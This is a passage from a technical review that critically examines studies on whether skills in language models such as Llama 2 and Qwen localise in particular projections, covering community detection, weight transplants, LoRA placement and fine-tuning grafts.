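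The score of Louvain's communities also has to be compared with that of the best division of a random network. Scoring higher than a random division of the same network would not be enough. McDiarmid and Skerman point out that a random division has a negative expected score in any network, so almost anything an algorithm finds will beat it.

Randomly rewiring the links is not ideal for the Llama 2 network either. Betzel warns that rewiring a network of correlations can produce networks that no data could have generated, because strong links from A to B and from B to C limit how weak the link from A to C can be. The links between projections have similar constraints because each link is a product of two skill profiles. A better test would be to give each dataset another dataset's skill counts at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the thinning. If the communities were just as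 strong with the shuffled counts, they would not depend on which skills the questions require.

### Skills that don't follow the human categories

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for communities among the 53 skills, linking two skills if they depend on the same projections. They compared these communities with the four categories in the psychological literature: memory and attention, executive functions, language, and social abilities. They repeated the comparison for all three models, both kinds of pruning and several amounts of pruning.

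| Measure of agreement | Range in the study | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.05 to 0.08 | 0 |
| Adjusted mutual information | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | At most 0.15 | About 0.14 for four equal communities |

Adjusted mutual information measures how much knowing a skill's community reduces uncertainty about its category, corrected for chance. The Jaccard index, which has no such correction, measures the overlap between the pairs of skills that share a community and the pairs that share a category. All three measures show agreement at about the chance level.

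Bhandari and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, where they say particular types of skill tend to occupy particular regions. But they did not apply their method to brain data, so it is unclear whether it would recover the four categories even from a brain. A score near 0 could result from poor skill labels, near-identical sparsities, the random thinning, or a model that organises skills in its own way. To tell these apart, they would need to test the method on a network known to have separate parts for separate skills. Han and colleagues found much higher agreement when they looked at shared neurons, which suggests that at least some of the mismatch comes from working with whole projections.

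### Different profiles without matching categories

Bhandari and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare the skill profiles of the communities of projections. The test compares the numbers in a table with those expected if every row had the same proportions. They found $p$ below 0.05 for all three models at every amount of pruning, and concluded that each community has its own mixture of skills.

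That is compatible with the poor match to human categories, as an invented example shows. Reasoning and planning are executive functions, while reading and naming are language abilities.

| | Reasoning | Planning | Reading | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Community 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

If the communities had the same profile, every number would be 50. The test squares each difference from 50, divides by 50 and adds up the results. This gives 16 and a $p$ of about 0.001, so the communities clearly differ. But they pair reasoning with reading, and planning with naming, so each pair mixes the human categories and the adjusted Rand index is −0.5.

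The chi-square test works only if the numbers in the table are counts of separate observations. If they were strengths in an arbitrary unit, choosing a unit ten times as large would change the first row to 6, 4, 6 and 4, lower the chi-square value to 1.6, and raise $p$ to about 0.66, although the profiles would be the same.

Bhandari and colleagues describe the input to their test only as the frequency of skills in each community. If they added up the strengths linking skills to projections, the totals would be very large. GPT-3.5 could have assigned as many as 87,000 skill labels, five for each of up to 17,400 questions. The sum would include all of those labels again for each projection, multiplied by its weights, so a community of 18 projections could easily have a total strength of more than 500,000. With totals that large, the test would find a significant difference between two communities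 whose profiles deviate from the average by only about 2%. A measure of how far the profiles differ would be more informative than a $p$ value, but the paper doesn't give one.

The test is also circular, like the earlier comparison between clusters of pruned models, because Louvain had already grouped projections with similar skill profiles. Using half of the questions to define the communities and the other half to test their profiles would avoid this.

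### Participation and the z-score

Bhandari and colleagues then measured each projection's role in the network with two scores from Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*. The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node's links are spread across communities. If $k_{is}$ is the strength of node $i$'s links to community $s$, and $k_i$ is their total strength, it is

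$$p_i = 1 - \sum_s \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

If a projection's links to three communities have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.38, so the coefficient is 0.62. A projection linked only to its own community would score 0, and one linked equally to all three would score 0.67, the maximum for three communities. The maximum for $n$ communities is $1 - 1/n$, so it approaches 1 only when there are many.

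The within-community z-score measures how strongly a node is linked to the rest of its community. It is calculated by subtracting the community's average from the node's total link strength inside the community, then dividing by the community's standard deviation. A projection with a total of 26, in a community with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, has a score of 1.5. Guimerà and Amaral call a node a hub if its score is at least 2.5.

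Most projections in the Llama 2 study had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0, which Bhandari and colleagues take as a sign that the communities communicate extensively with each other. But coefficients are high by default in a dense network. For example, if 200 equally linked projections were divided arbitrarily into ten communities of 20, every projection would have a coefficient of 0.90. If links inside communities were twice as strong as links between them, the coefficient would only fall to 0.89, and if they were five times as strong, to 0.83. A range of 0.6 to 1.0 is therefore weak evidence about whether the communities are real or how they interact.

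Guimerà and Amaral would read the same values as a sign of weak communities. They call a non-hub node "kinless" when its coefficient is above 0.80, because its links are spread too evenly for it to clearly belong to any community. In the chemical networks of 12 organisms, they found that 76–86% of the nodes had coefficients of at most 0.05, meaning that practically all their links were inside their own community.

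The coefficient also depends on the sizes of the communities. Pedersen and colleagues showed this in a network of 500 airports. Eight of the ten airports with the highest coefficients were in Central and South America, mainly because they belonged to a small community. The researchers corrected for community size by subtracting the links expected in randomly rewired networks, which put New York and Frankfurt among the highest. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* derives another size-corrected version, which depends mostly on how unequal a node's links are, regardless of the communities. In a network with nearly equal links, that version would be high for every node.

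Channel pruning gave uniformly high coefficients, while block pruning gave a wider range. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that channel pruning brings out the model's distributed nature. Uniformly high coefficients would also be expected if channel pruning removes the same share of every projection and so leaves them with almost identical links.

The z-scores ranged from about −3 to 3 under block pruning and −4 to 3 under channel pruning. By definition, the scores within each community have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of about 200 values from a normal distribution is usually close to 3, so any network of this size would give roughly this spread. The formula in the supplement uses each projection's total link strength, including links to other communities, whereas Guimerà and Amaral count only links within its own. If the calculation followed the printed formula,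 a high score would mean that a projection has strong links in general, perhaps because pruning removed little of it, rather than that it is central to its community.

A third analysis used the network's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much of the pattern of links lies along each of its main directions. Bhandari and colleagues interpreted gaps between the eigenvalues as a sign of well-defined communities. But the three invented projections from the previous section have eigenvalues of about 21,819, 279 and 0. The gap after the first reflects the strength that all the projections share, and only the second eigenvalue contains any information about their differences.

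### Fine-tuning the communities

The fine-tuning experiment was a more direct test, since it measured accuracy instead of more properties of the network. Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with datasets that require a similar mixture of skills, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They then compared four versions of each model:

- They trained only the projections in the matched community.
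- They trained a "random" set of the same size. For each projection in the community, they chose one of the same kind from one or two layers away that was not in the community.
- They trained all the projections in the network.
- They did no training.

Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the training questions, with two questions at a time and a learning rate of 0.00001. Validation used a separate set of 100 questions.

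Training all the projections gave the highest accuracy for Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, under both kinds of pruning. Training the matched community did not give significantly higher accuracy than training the random set, even though the matched community's weights changed the most. The weights in the other two trained versions changed by smaller, roughly similar amounts. Communities from block pruning generally changed more than those from channel pruning, also without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

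Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models store knowledge in a distributed way. The advantage of training everything is weak support for that conclusion, because that version had far more weights to adjust. The Llama 2 community described on Hugging Face has 18 attention projections with about 302 million weights, or 4.5% of the model. All the projections in layers 3 to 30 have about 5.7 billion weights, 19 times as many. Training everything could give better results even if the model had perfectly separate modules, because it includes every module the task needs.

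The comparison with the random set is fairer because both sets have the same size, but the random set also matches the community in the kinds of projection it contains and, almost exactly, in their depth. If a dataset depends on, say, the output projections in the middle layers, both sets will include some of them and both will benefit. Equal accuracy therefore suggests that the exact list of projections doesn't matter, but a skill could still depend on a certain kind of projection or a certain range of layers.

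A set drawn from any layer and of any kind would test the broader idea. Fine-tuning every community on each dataset in turn would be a better test. If the communities are real functional modules, performance on a maths dataset should improve more from training its own community than from training one that matches a reading dataset, and the reverse should hold for reading. This would resemble a double dissociation, with training in place of damage.

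The experiment may also have been too small to detect modest differences. If accuracy was measured on the 100 validation questions, a model that gets 60% right has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A 5-point difference between two sets could therefore go undetected on a single dataset, although averaging over many datasets would make it easier to detect.

The larger change in the community's weights is harder to interpret. Bhandari and colleagues compare it to the strengthening of connections between nerve cells during learning, and argue that it reflects larger gradients, since the training settings were the same. That would follow under the simplest training method, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. But they used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a weight with gradients ten times as large moves about as far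 as any other. Under AdamW, a weight moves further mainly when its gradients keep pointing in the same direction. The community's weights may therefore have received more consistent gradients than their neighbours, which would be a real and interesting difference, but the larger change did not make the model more accurate.

Even a better version of this experiment would show only where training can improve a skill, which may not be where the model already performs it. A functional module is defined by what happens when it is damaged. The study pruned the model to build the network but did not remove the resulting communities, so it has not shown that any skill depends on one. The natural next step would be to disable each community and measure which datasets the model does worse on.

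Bhandari and colleagues summarise the result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that language models lack the sharply localised specialisation of some biological systems. But in the discussion, right after reporting that the communities had no clear advantage, they write that skills in language models are "more rigidly localized within specialized cortical regions". This is probably a drafting error, because the next sentence contrasts the human brain with language models that adapt broadly across their weights. Their results fit the abstract better.

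### The comparison with bird brains

Bhandari and colleagues describe three ways to organise a nervous system. In their account, an octopus has strongly localised parts that work independently, and a human brain has specialised regions with a few links between them, which they call a small-world architecture. Birds and small mammals have "weak localisation", with specialised parts that rely heavily on communication across the whole brain. They place language models in this last group, and they kept the comparison in the shorter abstract for NeurIPS.

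The researchers did not analyse any brain data. They based their comparison with animal brains on the high participation coefficients, the finding that fine-tuning communities gave no advantage, and earlier papers about animal brains. The coefficients are close to what a dense network gives by default, and the fine-tuning result has no counterpart in birds.

The best available wiring diagram of a bird brain does not fit the three-way division either. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combined more than four decades of studies that traced nerve fibres in pigeons. It mapped 344 connections between 52 regions, about 13% of those possible. The network was modular, with hubs in regions that resemble the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of mammals. It was also a small-world network, the label that Bhandari and colleagues use for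 humans. Its clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a region are connected to each other, was 0.36, compared with 0.26 for random networks of the same size. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that bird and mammal brains follow the same principles of organisation.

In *Connectomes*, Kaiser (2023) reviews wiring diagrams from worms to humans and finds communities and hubs in all of them. The pigeon's communities are more spread out anatomically than human ones. Small mammals are harder to characterise. One estimate puts the density of connections within one hemisphere of the mouse cortex at 73%, but this includes connections about a million times weaker than the strongest ones. A map of 244 regions in the rat has at least 10,000 connections, about 17% of those possible, and divides into four subsystems.

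These networks also consist of physical connections, while the links in the Llama 2 network reflect only shared use. The closer equivalent in neuroscience is a network of regions that are active during the same tasks. Betzel notes that communities appear in those networks too, and that "wherever neuroscientists search for communities, communities tend to appear".

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a similar approach on two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It uses no skill labels or pruning, so it is not a replication of the Llama 2 study. It extracts 16,384 features from each layer with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feedforward layer using units that are easier to interpret. It then links features in the same layer that are active together on a million tokens of text. Both models had the small-world structure, communities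 and hubs found in the cortex, with similar values. If models this small share those properties with pigeons and humans, the properties cannot show which kind of brain a language model resembles.

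## Does one kind of projection carry reasoning?

Bhandari and colleagues looked for communities made up of different kinds of projection. Shao and Wu's simpler proposal, from May 2025, is that a single kind, the attention output projection, is mainly responsible for reasoning. They use "reasoning" to mean solving hard problems, mostly in mathematics, through a long series of written steps. They also conjecture that the other projections together are mainly responsible for fluent conversation.

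Shao and Wu compared pairs of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 families and a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, made by training that base model on solutions from its much larger model R1. Some of their results are striking, especially at 1.5 billion parameters. But later evidence from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters is mostly against the idea that the output projection is enough for reasoning, or even that it matters most.

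### Comparing weights before and after training

Shao and Wu first measured how much reasoning training had changed each projection. They subtracted the base model's weights from the reasoning model's, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. The output projection changed most in the model pairs with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and second most in the 1.5-billion pair. In the 14- and 32-billion pairs, it changed at least twice as much as any other projection.

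This comparison understates the difference, because a larger matrix has more squares to add up. Each feedforward projection in the 32-billion-parameter model has about five times as many weights as an output projection. A typical weight in the output projection must therefore have moved more than four times as far as a typical feedforward weight.

Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value. For most projections the results formed a single peak around zero, but for the output projection they formed two. The two peaks are harder to interpret because the plots limit values to between −1 and 1. If values outside that range were moved to its ends, any projection with many large relative changes would show a peak at each end.

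A large change in weights is weak evidence of a large change in function. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) found that how much a layer's weights changed did not track how much its internal organisation changed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared the outputs of each stage before and after a model learned to reason with tools. Attention and feedforward outputs both drifted gradually with depth, and the feedforward outputs drifted slightly more. A feedforward stage's output can drift even if its own weights stay the same, because earlier changes alter its input.

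### Transplanting projections

In the second test, Shao and Wu copied one kind of projection from the reasoning model into the base model, in every layer and without any further training. They scored the hybrids on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair:

| Copied from the reasoning model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
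|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value | 0 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Gate, up and down | 0 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Everything (reasoning model) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The hybrid with new output projections nearly matched the reasoning model, and it is surprising that it worked at all. But it solved only four more problems than the base model, and Shao and Wu give no error bars. Even if the hybrid solved the same two problems as the base model plus four others, four changes in the same direction would have a $p$ value of 0.125.

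The zeros are also weak evidence that feedforward projections don't matter for reasoning. In the example Shao and Wu give, the hybrid with new feedforward projections repeated phrases such as "walking speeds increase" instead of answering. A model that can't produce sentences can't show any reasoning it might have acquired. Its failure shows that the two models' parts are incompatible, but the feedforward projections could still be essential in the reasoning model they came from.

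Some independent evidence suggests that attention changed in this pair. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) estimated the importance of each attention head before and after reasoning training, and found that some heads became more important. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying solutions to imitate, produced far fewer of these heads, and they were scattered across the layers. But each head uses slices of all four attention projections, so this is not evidence for the output projection in particular.

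In the 7-billion-parameter pair, transplanting the output projection lengthened the answers but no longer improved accuracy much. Shao and Wu attribute this to the normalisation weights, which rescale the residual stream before each stage and differ more between the two models at larger sizes. When they transplanted these weights along with the output projection, the hybrid still failed to reason. They suggest that the rest of the base model was then incompatible with the new normalisation. This might be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it accounts for failure whether or not the normalisation weights are transplanted. A simpler explanation is that the output projection is not enough at this size.

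*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly the opposite hybrid, built from the same 7-billion-parameter pair. It kept the reasoning model's attention, embeddings and normalisation, and replaced only the feedforward projections with those of the base model. The hybrid scored 5.0% on AIME 2025 and averaged 29.4% on four tests of mathematics and science, with answers of about 1,200 tokens. It should have reasoned well if the output projection carried reasoning.

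They then trained a small add-on for each layer to imitate the missing change in the feedforward stage. With these add-ons, the average rose to 55.2%, and answers grew to about 7,200 tokens. Retraining the hybrid's normalisation weights instead gave only 29.9%, so poorly matched normalisation was probably not its main problem. A hybrid made from a 32-billion-parameter pair also showed little sign of reasoning.

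This does not prove that reasoning is in the feedforward projections, because about 32% of the answers from Hu and colleagues' hybrid broke down into repetition. The add-ons contained 229,000 features, or learned units, of which 811 responded only to the formatting around the question. Restoring just these 811 raised the average from 29.4% to 46.5%, about two thirds of the total gain, while answers stayed short. Much of the gain therefore came from making the hybrid coherent again. Still, the experiment shows that the output projections were not sufficient, even with the rest of the attention stage trained to match them.

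### Training only some projections

Transplants did not work in larger models, so Shao and Wu trained selected parts of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. They also trained the embeddings and the output head, because training did not stabilise without them, and left the normalisation weights trainable by default. The output head is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token predictions, and is separate from the attention output projections. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

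| Parts trained | Weights trained (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings and head | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| Embeddings, head and output | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| Embeddings, head and all four attention projections | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| All | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

Training only the output projections, embeddings and head solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems, as many as training all the weights, and ran more than three times as fast. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, training all the weights gave about 14 more correct answers. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Both methods scored 0.266 on AIME, but on GPQA Diamond training all the weights scored 0.530, compared with 0.485 for the smaller set.

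Training only the embeddings, head and normalisation (second row) raised the number of AIME problems solved by just one compared with no training, and lowered both other scores. The improvement from the second row to the third must therefore come from also training the output projections.

But the test does not show whether the output projections are special, because Shao and Wu did not train another kind of projection in their place. The query projections in this model are the same size. If the model also solved 11 problems after training those with the embeddings and head, the result would show only that training 1.7 billion attention weights is enough to learn from 1,000 examples. Training the query, key and value projections as well brought little further gain, but this doesn't settle the question, because two kinds of projection could each be sufficient alone, with no further gain from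 training both.

Shao and Wu also argue that training all the weights leads to overfitting, with the large feedforward projections memorising the examples. They base this on how the training error fell. However, the fully trained models scored highest on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond at both sizes, so even if they memorised some examples, they still learned more that helped on new questions.

### Destroying projections

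The fourth test most resembles the damage used to define a functional module. Shao and Wu disabled one kind of projection at a time in layers 5 to 30 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, either by setting the weights to zero or by replacing them with random numbers. They judged whether the model's reply was nonsense, fluent but off-topic, relevant, or correctly reasoned.

| Projection destroyed | Reply with zeros | Reply with random weights |
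|---|---|---|
| Query | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Key | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Value | Relevant | Fluent but off-topic |
| Output | Relevant | Relevant |
| Gate, up or down | Nonsense | Nonsense |

Removing the layers entirely also produced nonsense. Shao and Wu conclude that conversation depends on the query, key and feedforward projections, but not on the output projection. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than the rest. The table describes replies in one conversation, although they saw similar patterns in other conversations. They give no mathematics scores for the damaged models, so the test cannot show that reasoning depends on the output projection.

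The conclusion about queries and keys doesn't follow either. These projections affect the rest of the model only through the output projection. If the model can converse with all output from those 26 attention stages set to zero, it can also converse without their queries and keys. Zeroing the queries is probably more harmful than zeroing the output because the attention stage still adds a misleading, evenly weighted average to the stream.

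Earlier pruning experiments had suggested that many attention stages are dispensable. In *BlockPruner*, Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024) removed whole attention or feedforward stages from Llama 2 7B and 13B one at a time, always choosing the stage whose removal least harmed text prediction. Removing only attention stages did less harm than removing only feedforward stages until about 17% of the parameters were gone. In the 7B model, that is about 17 of the 32 attention stages, or 8 feedforward stages. Removing more attention stages than that sharply reduced accuracy.

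Zhong and colleagues tested common sense and school science, so the dispensable attention stages could still matter for longer reasoning. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) damaged the projections more selectively and measured reasoning directly. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it amplifies them. In layers 16–24 of Llama 3.1 8B, they deleted the strongest 1% of directions from one group of projections at a time. The table shows the loss in percentage points on five tests.

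| Projections damaged | GSM8K (school mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | DROP (questions about passages) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed puzzles) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Gate, up and down | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

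Damaging the value and output projections did the least harm on four of the five tests, the opposite of what Shao and Wu's hypothesis would predict. Damaging the queries and keys did the most harm on three tests, and damaging the feedforward projections did the most on the other two. None of the three kinds of damage raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 0.14, so the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This small effect is also hard to reconcile with the idea that queries, keys and feedforward projections mainly support conversation.

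Removing 1% of directions can remove a different share of a matrix's total strength in each kind of projection, so some of the differences could reflect how much was removed. Shihab and colleagues say their results do not show that queries and keys matter most. But every group of projections contributed to reasoning, and the group containing the output projection did not stand out.

### Where small adapters work best

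Engineers face a related question when they fine-tune a model cheaply. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A rank-16 adapter for one of Llama 2's 4,096 × 4,096 attention projections has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the projection itself. If reasoning depended mainly on an attention projection, we might expect adapters in the attention stage to learn it best.

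LoRA's developers recommended putting adapters in the attention stage, while others preferred the feedforward stage. In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) call the earlier evidence inconclusive and propose choosing the kinds of projection separately for each model and task. The AI company Thinking Machines reported a more consistent result in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). On Llama 3.1 8B, feedforward-only adapters learned clearly better than attention-only ones, and adding attention adapters to the feedforward ones didn't help further.

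The number of trainable weights did not explain the difference. Attention adapters of rank 256 had about 250 million weights but did worse than feedforward adapters of rank 128, which had about 240 million. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each placement. Attention adapters also did worse with a 30-billion-parameter model, with a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also found that attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest when models had to memorise documents.

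These results don't directly contradict Shao and Wu's training test, which changed whole output projections rather than adding low-rank corrections. Attention-only adapters also usually cover queries, keys and values, so they could perform poorly even if adapting the output projection helps. But if reasoning training mainly needed to change the output projection, freezing it should have hurt learning. The feedforward-only adapters left it frozen and learned about as well as adapters in every projection.

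Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, found a much smaller difference between attention and feedforward adapters. They also tried adapting just one of the 224 projections in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To choose it, they estimated how large a gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training. The estimate was largest for a down projection near the bottom of the model, so they put the adapter there. They compared this placement with others on seven tests, three of which appear in the table. The average without training is calculated from the separate scores they report for the original model.

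| Adapter placement | Average of seven tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.0 | 85.3 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Down projection in layer 1 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 48.2 | 56.9 |
| Output projection in layer 11 | 55.8 | 83.8 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
| All attention projections | 60.2 | 85.5 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| All feedforward projections | 60.1 | 84.4 | 47.4 | 39.7 |

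The single output projection did worst, but Zhang and colleagues chose it as an example of a projection with a small gradient, so its result is weak evidence about output projections in other layers. The single down projection beat both of the broad placements. Most of its lead came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both broad placements made the model much worse on that test than it was before training. On the two mathematics tests, the down projection's lead was at most 2 points. The down projection may therefore be a good place for an adapter largely because training there does less damage to what the model already knows.

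### Trained weights and the location of a skill

Zhang and colleagues' best projection had the largest expected gradient for mathematics, code, conversation and general instructions alike, even before any fine-tuning, so it is a poor candidate for a mathematics module. In Qwen3 8B, the projection with the largest expected gradient was in layer 6, again for all four kinds of data.

The reason is partly how gradients work. If a projection multiplies an input $x$ by its weights to give an output $y$, the gradient for the weight connecting input $j$ to output $i$ is, for one token,

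$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

A weight can have a large gradient simply because its input is large. In Llama's best down projection, one of the 14,336 inputs accounted for 93% of their total squared size. The error signal was also much stronger in early layers than in late ones. Both are general properties of the trained model, and neither shows that this projection performs any of the calculations in a mathematics problem.

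Training can also make the same improvement in more than one place. In Llama 2, each head's values pass straight from the attention average into the output projection, so doubling the head's value weights has exactly the same effect as doubling its slice of the output weights. If a skill improved because one head's contribution became stronger, training could have changed either projection. Finding the change in the output projection would show where training made it, but the skill would depend equally on both projections.

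Training may also make a model use a skill it already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested this with Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The base model answered 41.7% of problems correctly on its own. When it continued from an opening written by the trained model, it answered 77.7% correctly, slightly more than the trained model's own 75.1%. When the trained model continued from the base model's opening, it answered only 43.7% correctly. The base weights evidently already contained most of what the model needed to solve these problems, and training had mainly changed how it began its answers.

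Hu and colleagues found something similar for the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking an answer. They traced it to about 5,600, or 2.5%, of the features that represented how training had changed the feedforward stage. These features relied mostly on information that the base model already calculated. Removing them more than halved the length of answers, but accuracy stayed the same on three of the four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the other, AIME 2025.

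Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, compared training with removal more directly, in two small models that combine attention with recurrent parts, which carry a running summary of the text. In earlier work on such models, removing the recurrent parts had raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, compared with about 82-fold for removing attention. Yet attention was the best place to train in both models. In Falcon-H1 (0.5 billion parameters), attention-only adapters raised accuracy on GSM8K from 38.3% to 55.5%, while adapters in the recurrent parts raised it to 46.9%. In Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion), attention-only adapters raised it from 29.7% to 39.8%, while adapters in the recurrent parts lowered it to 14.8%. They ran each experiment once, and both models are far smaller than Llama 2 7B and have a different design.

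## Small sets of weights that carry a fine-tuned task

Ordinary fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights, but the new skill may depend on only a few of those changes. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) found that copying about one in 10,000 fine-tuned weights into the original model gave that model most of the skill. Later studies of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters found that reinforcement learning visibly changes only a minority of the weights. But quite different sets of weights can be enough for the same task, so finding one small set is weak evidence of a functional module.

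### Grafting

Grafting combines a model from before fine-tuning with the same model from after it. The combined model has the fine-tuned values for a chosen set of weights and the original values for all the others. If $\gamma$ is a list with a 1 for each weight in the set and a 0 for each other weight, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma\odot\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}$$

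Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the set of at most $s$ weights that gave the lowest error on the task:

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \text{error}(\theta_{\text{graft}})\quad\text{with at most } s \text{ ones in } \gamma$$

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers let each entry of $\gamma$ vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and adjusted the entries by gradient descent. They usually started from the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. Grafting those weights without the search worked much less well for small sets.

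The experiments used RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, each less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 2 7B. For RoBERTa, fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01%) were enough to reach about 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. GPT-2 needed up to 42,500 weights (0.05%).

The table compares three ways of choosing 0.01% of RoBERTa's weights. The "most sensitive" weights are those with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a weight affects the original model's predictions. Scores are percent accuracy, except for QQP, which uses F1.

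| Task | Random set | Most sensitive weights | Set found by the search | All fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| AG News (topic of news stories) | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 |

A graft can reach 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy while recovering less than 95% of the improvement, because the original model already gets some answers right. A random graft changes almost nothing, so its score roughly approximates the original model's. With that score as the baseline, the search recovered about 91% of the improvement on QNLI, 88% on QQP and all of it on SST-2.

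These results came from models trained with plain gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a single task with AdamW, they found a small graft that worked well only when they also penalised the total movement of the weights. AdamW is a standard choice for larger models, so the gradient-descent results may not carry over to them.

### Grafts for different tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues next trained one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once and searched it for a separate graft for each task. They measured the overlap between the grafts for tasks $i$ and $j$ as

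$$\text{overlap}_{ij} = \frac{|\gamma_i\cap\gamma_j|}{|\gamma_j|}$$

This measure depends on which graft's size is the denominator. Suppose the graft for sentiment has 2,000 weights, the graft for news topics has 500, and they share 100. The shared weights make up 5% of the sentiment graft but 20% of the topic graft. The Jaccard index gives a single figure for the pair by dividing the 100 shared weights by the 2,400 distinct weights in the two grafts combined, which is about 0.04.

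The grafts for most pairs of tasks overlapped very little. Related pairs, such as two sentiment tasks or two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, overlapped slightly more. Even a small overlap can be far above chance, because two random sets of 5,000 weights in a model this size would share less than one weight on average. The overlap also depends on the search, and was larger when Panigrahi and colleagues started the search for every task from the same set of most-changed weights.

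The effect of each graft on the other tasks is better evidence. Most grafts improved only their own task and a few related ones. The two sentiment tasks helped each other, as did the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Some effects went only one way. MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks, but the MRPC graft helped with QQP while the QQP graft didn't help with MRPC. The QNLI graft also helped with QQP, perhaps because both tasks contain questions. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks recovered about 70% of the improvement on those tasks, with little benefit for unrelated ones.

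This resembles a double dissociation, except that skills were added instead of removed. It is good evidence that a small model can store what it learns for different tasks in largely separate weights. But at least 99.9% of the weights in each grafted model came from the original model, and the skill may also depend on any of those.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. Between 4% and 31.5% of the weights had changed, compared with 85–94% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers it is given.

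They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Some of their results changed greatly when they used a much stricter tolerance.

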